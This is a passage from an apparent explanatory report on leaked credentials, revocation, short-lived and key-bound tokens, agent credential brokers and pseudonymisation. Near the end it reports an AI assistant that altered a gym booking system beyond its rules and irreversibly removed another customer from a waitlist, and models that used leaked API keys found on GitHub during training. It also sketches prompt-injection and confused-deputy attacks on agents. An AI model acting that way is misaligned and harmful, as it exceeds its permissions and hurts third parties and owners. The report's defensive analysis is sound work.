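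Helme argues that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days, so owners will have to automate either way, and that once a program does the renewing, how often it runs matters little. This answers SECOM well and TWCA in part. HARICA's point about attackers is harder to answer. APNIC's article makes the same point, noting that intruders now finish their work within hours, so halving a 90-day lifetime hardly affects them. Shorter lifetimes do limit how long an unnoticed theft can go on, but they won't stop a thief who acts on the first day.

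Revocation therefore still matters. The Forum's rules require authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, and they can do so on a large scale. *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which GoDaddy revoked certificates because it had made errors in issuing them. No theft was involved, and the affected sites included some belonging to the government of Gibraltar. Clear rules for the issuer evidently achieve more than relying on each certificate's owner to act would have.

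Browser makers are trying to make revocation lists usable again by collecting and compressing them centrally. The browser downloads the result in advance, so a thief can't get a revoked certificate accepted just by blocking a request during the visit. Chrome's version is heavily trimmed. APNIC's article reports that it held only 1,081 certificates, fewer than the one Let's Encrypt list described above.

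Mozilla designed CRLite to include every revocation. It uses Bloom filters, compact tables for testing whether a serial number belongs to a set, which never miss a revoked certificate but sometimes flag a good one. Because authorities publish their certificates in public logs, Mozilla can work out in advance which good ones the first filter would flag, then add a second filter to correct those mistakes, a third to correct the second's, and so on. According to APNIC, this shrank 6.7 gigabytes of serial numbers to 1.3 megabytes. In early 2025, Ristić was unsure whether central lists could handle every revocation, especially after a mass event like Heartbleed. The lists also take time to update, and APNIC's article criticizes revocation as far too slow.

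### Half a million working keys

Revoking an API key doesn't require informing browsers, so API keys shouldn't have this problem. Yet in September 2026, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* reported more than twice as many live credentials in public code as the company had found in Hugging Face's datasets.

The code came from The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories assembled for training language models. The snapshot closed on 7 August 2025. Truffle searched its 58 billion files for credentials and, on 27 and 28 July 2026, tried each one on the service that had issued it. It found 543,699 different credentials that still worked, in about 1.1 million places. It estimated when each had leaked from the date the file was last changed, using the earliest date if there were several copies. Any later edit to a file makes the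 leak look more recent than it was.

By this measure, the credentials that still worked had been public for a median of 784 days, and a tenth of them for more than 6.3 years. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) describes the oldest, a database login in a web server's configuration file from June 2009.

The median of 784 days covers only keys that still worked when tested, so it is not the typical life of a leaked key. Suppose that 1,000 keys leak every day, and that their owners revoke 990 of them within a day and never revoke the other ten. After four years, a scan would find live keys with a median age of about two years, although 99% of all leaked keys had lasted less than a day. The scan also excluded keys less than 354 days old, because nearly a year passed between the snapshot and the test. The snapshot holds only the current version of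 each repository's main branch, so it misses keys that owners had already removed from their files and may overrepresent the most neglected ones.

Studies that follow keys from the time of discovery are better evidence of how long they last. Truffle Security's earlier experiment, *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, checked newly leaked keys every day for 31 days and found that owners revoked about 25% of them in that time. GitGuardian has tracked the secrets it found in 2022 for longer. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), 70% still worked. By January 2026 that share had fallen only to 64%, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026).

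The samples and methods differ, but the figures are consistent. Roughly a quarter of keys stop working in the first month, and the rest do so at a very slow rate. If the keys remaining from 2022 kept failing at that last year's rate, half of them would still work nearly eight years from now.

### What GitHub blocks

GitHub tries to stop keys from becoming public. Its push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains a recognised secret, though the developer can override the block. GitHub turned this on by default for public repositories on 29 February 2024. Linuxiac reports that the rate at which recognised kinds of credential reached public code fell by about 53% in the 12 months around that date. The block is the obvious explanation for such a large drop, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

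Still, 199,843 of the live credentials appeared in files last changed after the block became the default. Developers may have overridden the block in some cases, but often it didn't apply. It recognises more than 200 kinds of token from over 180 providers, and 51.8% of the live credentials were in other forms. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that newer companies' keys are especially likely to be missed. It counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

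Some of the gaps are deliberate. Google's keys for its Gemini models begin with the same characters as its keys for Google Maps, which website owners are supposed to put in public pages. A filter that blocked one would also block the other. Database logins and private keys have no fixed format that identifies the provider, so GitHub checks for them only if an organisation switches this on, and it would not have blocked the developer's database key.

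Truffle also found that live credentials are more common in newer files, rising from 3.72 per million files dating from 2014 to 11.62 per million from 2025. Part of this rise would have appeared even if people had leaked keys at a constant rate, because owners and issuers have had eleven more years to revoke the keys from 2014.

### Why owners don't revoke

Many owners don't know that they have leaked anything, but many who are told still don't fix it. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails in 2025 to people whose public code contained a secret. That autumn, Truffle Security found 22,000 live secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller rivals of GitHub, and reported them to the owners and to partner companies. Truffle's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that six months later, 80.9% of the secrets still worked and 63.7% of the developers had made no attempt to fix the problem.

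Developers who tried to fix a leak often removed the key from the text but left it working. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, somebody had replaced the key in the file with a placeholder, which leaves the old version in the repository's history. In 2.3%, the owner had deleted the repository or made it private, and in 0.9% the owner had rewritten its history. These developers tried to delete the key, but only revoking it would have helped.

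Even a cybersecurity agency can take down a leak without promptly revoking every exposed key. In May 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put cloud keys and passwords in a public repository. The repository was taken down within hours. But according to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, it had also contained a key that allowed changes to all of the agency's code on GitHub, and that key still worked two days after Krebs's article.

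In large organisations, the knowledge needed to revoke a leaked key safely is also split between teams, according to an article in The Hacker News promoting GitGuardian's products. The security engineer who receives the warning can see that a key is dangerous but not which programs will stop working without it. The developers who might know are busy with other work, and other teams manage the accounts and the place where the company stores its keys. The request sits in a queue because revoking the key might cause an immediate outage with an obvious person to blame, while the theft that might follow from leaving it alone may not happen this year, or ever.

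GitGuardian advises companies to disable a leaked key only after they have issued a new one, switched every program to it and watched for errors. Truffle advises disabling the leaked key immediately, then creating a new one and updating the programs. How much time an owner has depends on where the key leaked. When Truffle planted a decoy AWS key in a public repository on each of three platforms, strangers tried the GitHub key 43 times within an hour, the GitLab key twice in the first hour, and the Bitbucket key not at all in 48 hours. A company that spends a week tracing programs while its key is public on GitHub is taking a very large risk. The key that the developer pasted into an assistant might defensibly stay active for an hour during the switch, but not for a week, because thieves tried some of Dragos's planted keys within hours.

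Delay in replacing stolen credentials can also turn one breach into several. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* describes two attacks in 2025 on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. The second came three weeks after the first. The attackers used tokens they had stolen earlier, which the owners still hadn't replaced, to spread a program that copied itself from project to project.

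### When the issuer steps in

The issuer of a key doesn't need to wait for the owner. GitHub forwards leaked tokens to the companies that issued them, under a partner programme, and some of those companies revoke the tokens automatically. The Stack v3 scan suggests that this makes an enormous difference. Linuxiac gives these figures:

| Credential | Found in public code | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
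| npm token | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Hugging Face token | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub token | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL login | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL login | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

Automatic revocation probably explains much of why the leaked npm tokens stopped working, though not all of it. npm's *Protecting package publishers* announced that npm would revoke valid leaked tokens and email their owners. But GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) also describes plans to abolish npm's older tokens and limit the newer ones to seven days. Many of the 101,886 tokens may therefore have stopped working because npm retired them, whether or not anyone had noticed the leak.

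Automatic revocation can take only seconds. Truffle set up a program that scanned each upload to a GitHub repository and revoked any GitHub token it found, and a test token stopped working 12 seconds after the upload. Since March 2026, GitHub (2026) has also let anyone, even without an account, submit almost any kind of GitHub token they find, and it revokes the token if it is valid. This is hard to abuse, because anyone who has a working token to submit could already do worse than cancel it. GitLab's *Automatic response* describes a similar service that passes keys on to other issuers.

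However, GitHub's programme doesn't oblige partners to revoke anything, and several large ones prefer not to. Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026) summarises a sponsored interview in which Ayrey said that OpenAI and Slack revoke exposed keys outright, while AWS and Google mostly don't. AWS says it instead attaches a quarantine policy, which forbids some actions but leaves the key working to avoid disrupting the customer's systems. It then notifies the customer by email, on a dashboard and through a support case.

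Quarantining a leaked AWS key still leaves a lot open to a thief, but suddenly revoking it could do more harm than the leak, because customers run hospitals and payment systems on AWS. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that Truffle rechecked 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 9,308, or 88%, still worked. Of these, 768 gave full control of a company's account, and The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* adds that 526 were root keys, which belong to the account's owner and have the widest powers. The UK's Ministry of Justice evidently considers the quarantine too weak, since its *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* describes the ministry's own automatic response, which starts as soon as AWS reports a leak. Notification probably helps somewhat. Truffle found that AWS keys on GitHub were about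 four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket, and credits GitHub's partner programme.

Some efforts aim to involve more issuers in revoking leaked keys. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be revoked, or in the process of being revoked, within 60 seconds of its discovery. In late 2026, Truffle Security announced on its blog, *The Dig*, a programme to get 1.4 million live secrets revoked. The participating issuers include Hugging Face, Notion and Twilio.

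None of this would help with the key in the developer's script. A company that runs its own PostgreSQL database issues its own passwords, so GitHub and Truffle would have no outside issuer to notify. Anyone who found the key could at best email the company and hope the message reached the right person. If the developer is too embarrassed to mention the mistake, the key will keep working until an administrator happens to change it.

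## How can a system make a leaked credential useless?

The database key in the developer's script keeps working after a leak because it has no expiry date and the server accepts it from anyone. The company could instead give its programs credentials that expire within minutes, grant access only to what one task needs, and work only for the program that requested them. Such a credential soon stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

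Most of the technology that can make a leaked credential useless is older than AI agents, but the advice on combining it for agents is recent and partly unfinished. The most detailed plan is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity software. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document.

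Governments give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that thieves can steal an agent's keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. It recommends giving every agent its own keys. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on the subject. If the project goes ahead, it should produce a practical guide based on laboratory demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses.

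### One query, step by step

Suppose the developer's company asks an AI agent to find out why last night's import of customer addresses failed. The agent needs to read one table of import errors in the customer database.

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the context to the model, the model replies with the name of a tool to use, and the program runs that tool and adds the result to the context, repeating until the task is finished. Because the program runs the tools, it can hold credentials that the model never receives. Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent as a workload, the industry term for running software that has to identify itself to other systems.

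In this design, a query would work as follows:

1. When the agent's program starts, the company's identity service checks what software is running and where. It then issues a certificate with the agent's name, valid for an hour.
2. The program presents the certificate to the company's authorization server. It asks for a token to read the import errors on behalf of the developer who assigned the task.
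3. The authorization server checks the company's rules and issues a token for that one table, valid for five minutes.
4. The model writes a query. A broker, which is a separate program outside the model's context, attaches the token and sends the query to the database service.
5. The database service checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, then returns the rows. The broker passes the rows to the model but keeps the token.
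6. The token expires. If the model needs to run another query later, the program requests a new token.

The database service is a small program in front of the company's PostgreSQL server, which is set up to check passwords and not tokens.

A program that fetches its passwords from a secure store needs a password for the store too, and developers have often put that password in a file, where it can leak like any other. The first step of the new design solves this problem by having the identity service check evidence about the program instead. Kasselman and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, including signed statements from the machine's hardware, a fingerprint of the software, and records from the system that started the program. One kind may be enough for a low-risk task, while a riskier task may need several. The certificate renews automatically, and the identity service can repeat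 its checks each time, though an intruder who has taken over the machine might still pass them.

### Asking for less

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard RFC 8693 by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a procedure the program can use for the second and third steps. The program sends the authorization server a token that represents the developer and, optionally, another that represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs. The server returns a new token, which can grant much less access than the developer has. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.

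A token request that lists two services and two permissions covers all four combinations. An agent that needs to read from the database and write to a ticket system should therefore make two requests, because a single token for both would also let it write to the database and read every ticket.

The company also has to choose between delegation and impersonation. A delegated token identifies both the developer and the agent acting for them. With impersonation, the database service can't tell the agent from the developer, so an investigator reading the service's log after a leak might not know which of them ran a query.

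Exchanging a token for a new one leaves the original valid, and revoking the original doesn't automatically cancel the new one. If the developer leaves the company at noon and an administrator revokes their token, the token the agent got in exchange may work until it expires. This is tolerable if that token lasts five minutes. A more serious mistake is to let anyone exchange tokens without proving who they are. Jones and colleagues warn that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others.

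Narrow permissions protect against mistakes as well as theft. If the token for the import errors leaks, a thief can read a list of failed addresses, which is bad for the customers on it, but can't read the medical records or change anything. By contrast, the key in the developer's script gave access to the whole database.

### Keeping the token out of the context

Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools need. Otherwise the model could reveal them, for instance after a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The rule also prevents most of the copying that occurs once a key enters a context. If the broker adds the token after the model has written its query, the token doesn't reach the model's provider, the chat history, the agent's saved notes or any dataset made from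 them.

This only works if the agent can't get the broker's secrets another way. Coding agents can often run commands and read files, and the assistant that collected all the variables on a user's computer would have found a token stored there. The broker should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine. It also has to remove any secrets from the responses it sends back, because some services repeat the whole request, including the token, in an error message, which the program would then add to the context.

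Other programs can leak the token after the broker has sent it. The database service might consist of several smaller programs that pass the request along, and one of them might write the token to a log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log a token's identifier or a scrambled form instead. They also recommend that tools not forward the tokens they receive. A tool that needs to call another service can exchange its token for a new one, and programs within a service can use a transaction token, which is valid for one operation with fixed details. In their example, an attacker finds an ordinary access token in a crash report and uses it to make a new payment for a larger amount. A transaction token would not allow this, because it authorises only the original amount.

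### Tokens that fail in other hands

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as the standard RFC 9449, describes a way to change this. The agent's program first creates a private key and a matching public key. It includes the public key when it requests a token, and the authorization server ties the token to that key.

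Each time the program uses the token, it also sends a fresh proof:

$$\text{proof} = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{id},\ H(\text{token})\big)$$

Here $k$ is the private key, the method and address describe the request, the id is a number used only once, and $H(\text{token})$ is a short fingerprint of the token. The database service checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the token belongs to that key. Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature, because the private key never leaves the program. On some machines, special hardware holds the key, so even an intruder may be unable to copy it.

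A thief who intercepts a whole request gets both the token and a proof, which covers the request's address but not its content. If the database service accepts all queries at one address, the thief might be able to reuse the proof with a different query. The service can prevent this by accepting only recent proofs and rejecting any proof whose id it has already received.

An older standard, RFC 8705, ties the token to the certificate that the program uses to open an encrypted connection, so the program doesn't have to sign each request. But many companies route traffic through intermediate servers that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the database service may not receive the program's certificate. Signed proofs pass through such servers more easily.

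Neither standard protects against someone who can run code inside the program, because that person can make the program sign requests. Fett and colleagues, writing about malicious code in a web page, say there is most likely no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out. The attacker could also create signed proofs with future dates and use them later from elsewhere. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just issued.

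According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky already requires these proofs for every authorised request, and a security standard for open banking accepts them as one of two ways to bind a token to its user.

### How long a thief has

The usable window of a leaked credential is the time from the leak until the credential expires or until revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

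$$W = \min(t_{\text{expiry}},\ t_{\text{revoked}}) - t_{\text{leak}}$$

The time $t_{\text{revoked}}$ is when the last server stops accepting the credential, which may be well after an administrator issues the command to revoke it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker could use the old approval after the company has withdrawn it. Tokens that carry their own proof of validity can cause a similar delay, and they often keep working until they expire.

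Suppose that tokens last an hour, that one of them leaks at a random moment in its life, and that nobody revokes it. On average it has 30 minutes left. If $L$ is the token's lifetime and the thief acts after a delay $d$, the chance that the token still works is

$$P(\text{valid}) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

A leaked token will have expired if a thief waits three hours to use it. But if 60 tokens leak at evenly spaced points in their lifetimes and a thief tries each one two minutes after it leaks, 58 will still work. The table shows the chance of a leaked token still working for tokens with other lifetimes.

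| Lifetime | Thief acts after 2 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 3 hours | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 0% |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

Short lifetimes therefore work very well against people who find a token in an old log, a backup or a training dataset, but poorly against someone who is watching the traffic. Assuming a random moment also understates the risk, because programs tend to request a token just before they use it. An attacker who copies requests as they arrive, as one apparently did in the Dragos study, gets tokens with most of their life left. Key binding helps in this case because the thief can't use even a fresh token without the private key.

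*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and the cloud companies that serve them, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the data is more sensitive. Galluzzo and Regenscheid don't derive the hour from measurements of theft, and they acknowledge that a single limit is very hard to set because systems differ in their other protections. They suggest that companies consider these protections when choosing a lifetime, so a company that can revoke tokens quickly, detect suspicious use or bind tokens to a device might reasonably accept a longer one.

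Kasselman and colleagues call short-lived credentials a significant improvement but don't quantify the benefit. The decoy credentials that Dragos and Truffle planted provide some evidence. A one-hour limit would probably have stopped part of the Dragos theft, but it would have done little against the strangers who tried Truffle's GitHub key within its first hour. However, these experiments measured how soon strangers tried a key that stayed valid, and thieves might act faster if they expected keys to expire. A better test would leak matching decoys in the same places, with lifetimes of five minutes, an hour or a day, and count how many still worked when somebody tried them.

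The near absence of working npm tokens in Truffle's scan can't isolate the effect of expiry either, because npm also revoked and retired tokens.

### After a leak

If a five-minute token leaks, the company can tell the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to that agent, then wait for the leaked one to expire. If a permanent credential such as the developer's database key leaks, somebody has to rotate it, which takes five steps.

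1. **Issue a replacement.** Changing the password in PostgreSQL immediately locks out every program that still has the old one. To avoid this, the administrator can create a second database user with the same permissions, or preferably fewer.
2. **Move every program to it.** The server's log of logins shows which programs still use the old user, including any that nobody remembered.
3. **Disable the old credential.** PostgreSQL checks a password only when a connection opens, so the administrator also has to close existing connections. Otherwise a thief who is already connected can stay.
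4. **Check that the server refuses it.** Somebody should try to log in with the old key, on the main server and on every copy of the database that accepts logins.
5. **Examine its use.** The logs from the moment of the leak onwards may show connections from unfamiliar addresses or unusually large queries. The administrator should also look for new users, because a thief may have created one to get back in.

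Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend the same overlap between old and new for the keys that authorization servers use to sign tokens, and want software to manage it. They also require organisations to destroy every copy of a retired signing key, including those in backups, because somebody might otherwise recover the key and use it on a system that was never notified that the key was retired.

The overlap lets a thief keep using the old key until the third step. If it takes six hours to find and move all the programs, the old key works for at least six hours. A company that knows in advance which programs use each credential can finish much faster. If a thief is already using the key, it is better to disable it first, even though this causes an outage.

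The examination is also limited to what the logs record. Many databases record logins but not what each user read, so the company may learn that a stranger connected for eight minutes without learning which customers to warn. Kasselman and colleagues want agent systems to record at least the agent, the person it acts for, the data it requested, whether the request succeeded, and the time. The logs should make any tampering evident.

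### Bait for thieves

A company needs to know about a leak before it can start rotating the leaked credential. Canary credentials, the fake keys that Dragos used to test AI providers, can give it early warning of leaks from its own systems. The company could put one in a configuration file that its agents can read, another in its vector store and a third in its backups. As in the Dragos study, any attempt to log in with a canary is suspicious, and because each place holds a different one, the company can tell which place leaked.

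Canaries can interrupt a theft if the thief finds them together with real keys. Suppose a file contains one real key and three canaries, which are fake keys that look just like it but trigger an alarm when used. A thief who tries them in random order has a three in four chance of starting with a canary. If the alarm automatically disables the real key within seconds, that key may no longer work by the thief's second attempt. But this fails if the thief can tell the fake keys from the real one, or tries all four at once. It also fails if a person has to respond to the alarm and doesn't see it in time.

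A retired key can double as a canary. Once every program has moved to the new credential, nobody should be using the old one, so an attempt to use it may mean that it leaked or that a forgotten program still has it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for references to retired keys.

The intruder might be an AI model rather than a person. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models used leaked keys.

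### Secrets that outlive the tokens

A system with short-lived tokens still contains some long-lived secrets. Many services issue a refresh token with the access token, so that a program can get a new access token every hour without asking the user to log in again. A thief who takes a refresh token that lasts 90 days can keep getting new access tokens for up to 90 days. The one-hour limit protects only against thieves who took the access token alone.

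Refresh tokens do have an advantage over longer-lived access tokens, because the program has to go back to the issuer every hour, and the issuer can refuse to grant a new access token each time. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra protection for refresh tokens that programs use without a person present, such as binding them to a key and monitoring their use. For particularly sensitive systems, they suggest not using refresh tokens at all.

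The authorization server's signing key is the most dangerous secret in the design. Anyone who has it can create tokens for any user, with any permissions and expiry date, and the database service will accept them. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo explains that this attack is much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. The draft he wrote with Regenscheid requires special hardware for these keys in all but low-risk systems. It recommends replacing them at least every 30 days if a cloud company uses one key for several customers, every three months if each customer has its own, and every year if an agency runs the system itself.

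In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had stopped rotating keys of this type in 2021, after its manual procedure led to a major outage. The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to open organisations' email. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft also addresses this kind of failure, by requiring that a key made for one group of customers not work for another.

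The example company would have at least two such secrets: the signing key and the password the database service uses to log in to PostgreSQL. That password is as powerful as the key in the developer's script, but it is safer because it is stored in one place that no model can read, and because the company can replace it without changing any other program.

### When renewal fails

Microsoft's outage suggests a general drawback of short-lived tokens, which is that each renewal can fail. A program with a permanent key needs no renewals, but one that runs all year on one-hour tokens needs at least 8,760. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, each such program will have about one failure a year. With five-minute tokens, it would have about ten.

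A program can usually recover from a failed token renewal by trying again, if it doesn't wait until the token is about to expire. If it first tries to renew a one-hour token after 30 minutes, it can keep working through a 30-minute outage of the authorization server. With a five-minute token renewed halfway through, it has only two and a half minutes. Shorter lifetimes therefore give a thief less time to use a stolen token, but they also leave engineers less time to repair the server before every agent in the company stops.

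Short-lived credentials prevent one common kind of outage, in which somebody forgets to renew a certificate by hand once a year. Kasselman and colleagues write that such credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry, but this is too optimistic because the issuer itself can fail. A company can reduce that danger by running several authorization servers, though each then needs a signing key or a share in one. Where an interruption could hurt someone, such as in running hospital equipment, a longer lifetime combined with key binding may be safer.

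### One broker, many databases

A broker moves API keys out of the agents, but one that serves 50 agents can obtain credentials for everything those agents may use. An intruder who takes over the broker doesn't need to break into the agents one by one. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that agents become attractive targets when they collect prompts, company documents and API keys in one place.

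Whether this is an improvement depends on how much better the company can protect one broker than 50 agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of 50 agents has a permanent key to a different database and a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The company should then expect to lose one database a year. If an intruder instead has a 1% chance each year of taking over a well-guarded broker, the expected loss is only half a database a year. But a break-in would expose all 50 databases at once, which might destroy a company that could have survived the smaller losses.

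The company can split the risk by running separate brokers for its most sensitive data. It can also let the authorization server decide what each agent may do, so that the broker can't approve its own requests. An intruder who got into the broker could then misuse the tokens passing through it, but could not create a token for a table that no agent is allowed to read. Setting all this up takes expertise. A small company with one database and one agent could get much of the benefit with far less work by using a database user with narrow permissions, keeping the password outside the model's context, and rotating it reliably.

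### When nobody steals anything

An attacker may not need the credential if the agent will use it on the attacker's behalf. In the example, the import errors include text that customers typed into an address form. A customer could have typed an instruction to look up another customer's medical record and copy it into the error report. If the model follows the instruction, the broker attaches a valid token and signs the request, so the database service receives a request that looks legitimate. Expiry and key binding don't prevent this because the request comes from the authorized program while the token is still valid.

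The narrow token does help here. It covers only the import errors, so the database service rejects the query for the medical record. But an agent that answers questions about medical records needs a token that grants access to them, and an attacker can then misuse that access.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls this pattern a confused deputy and illustrates it with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent, so the company is slow to notice. In another example, an employee asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because it has permission to change any file.

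An agent can also misuse its access without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case that ABC News reported in August, in which someone asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. A booking system that enforced its own rules would have prevented this, but an expiring token would not have.

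According to CyberScoop, some AI companies admit that prompt injection may never be solved. The joint guidance therefore recommends that a person approve any action with serious consequences, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "approve" in the agent's own window should not be enough. The authorization server should ask the user separately, for example through a phone notification, and issue the necessary token only after the user agrees. This works for a few important decisions a day, but a person who receives 200 notifications a day will probably start approving them without reading, so the company still has to keep most tasks harmless. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would exclude an agent that reads medical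 records.

### Twenty seconds

A stolen token that works only briefly can still give a thief enough time to copy a database. A table of 100,000 customers with two kilobytes about each is 200 megabytes, which takes 20 seconds to download at ten megabytes a second. Shortening the token's life from an hour to five minutes would not prevent this theft.

For this kind of loss, limits on quantity matter more than limits on time. The database service could return at most 50 rows for each task, or only the rows of the customer whose problem the agent is working on. It could also block a token that is suddenly used to request far more data than similar tasks usually need. With a limit of 50 rows, a thief with a valid token gets the data of 50 customers instead of 100,000. If the customer from the developer's script is one of the 50, the thief can still read the diagnosis long after the token has expired.

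## What can protect information that cannot be replaced?

The company can replace the database key in the developer's script, and the server will then reject the old key. This doesn't work for the customer's medical history, which can't be replaced, because someone who learns a diagnosis can use it without checking it with a server.

Several other kinds of information have the same problem. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot replace them. A trade secret, such as a recipe or a chip design, loses its value once competitors know it. If a model has learned instructions for making a virus spread more easily, nobody can change the biology that makes those instructions work. And if a thief has used a stolen key to copy files, a new key protects only the files the thief hasn't copied.

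The harm can also come long after the theft. In October 2020, a blackmailer emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and threatened to publish their therapists' notes unless they paid. The thief had copied the notes about two years earlier. A stolen token would have expired by then, but the notes could still do patients serious harm.

Most of the protection therefore has to be in place before the information leaks. A company can separate the sensitive facts from the person's name, keep them out of the training data, or train the model so that no single record affects it much.

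### Replaceable names

The developer copied a real medical record into the script to test the code. A record with an identifier such as P-7Q4M instead of the name and date of birth would probably have exposed the same bug. The company would keep the table that links identifiers to names in a separate system. Anyone who read the leaked script would then learn only that somebody had this diagnosis.

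This practice is called pseudonymisation, and it makes part of the record replaceable. If the company deletes the customer's row from the table, nobody can use the table to connect the code to the customer, even in copies of the record the company can't reach. Destroying an encryption key has a similar effect on backups, but pseudonymisation leaves the diagnosis readable.

The code that replaces an insurance number should be random. Some companies instead run the number through a hash function, which turns it into a string that looks random. But there are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

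Substitutes also work for some things that people can't change. A phone used to pay in shops can send a substitute card number, which the bank can cancel without issuing a new card. When someone logs in to a website with a fingerprint, a well-designed phone compares the finger with a pattern stored on the phone, then signs the login with a private key. The website never receives the fingerprint, so a thief can't steal it by breaking into the website.

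Removing names from data often isn't enough to protect the people in it. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data that a state agency had stripped of names. She matched his birth date, sex and ZIP code with a list of voters she had bought for $20.

Whether a reader can identify the customer also depends on what that reader already knows. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators agree on common positions, takes this view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026. In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital can identify the patients, but the extracts may be anonymous for the institute. The board suggests testing whether anyone could isolate one person's record,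 link it to other data, or infer something about that person from it. Records with many precise fields are the most likely to fail this test.

An AI provider can't necessarily rely on the same argument. If it handles the coded record only on the company's behalf, the company's knowledge counts under the draft. The company can look up the code, so the record is personal data for the provider too.

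### Collecting less and removing names

An AI developer that gathers text from the web has no table of codes and must first find the personal data. A second draft from July 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends deciding beforehand what data the model needs. The developer should then skip websites that consist largely of sensitive data or clearly object to scraping, and consider using invented data instead of real people's. During collection, filters can remove data in a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. Placeholders can replace names where feasible.

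Names are harder to find than phone numbers because "Grace" and "May" are also ordinary words. Hospitals have worked on this problem for years so that they can share patients' notes with researchers. In 2016, Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network that missed about 2.6% of the identifying words in one standard collection of notes and 0.75% in another.

These rates sound low, but a note can contain many identifiers. If a program misses each identifier with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ identifiers remains is

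$$1-(1-m)^n$$

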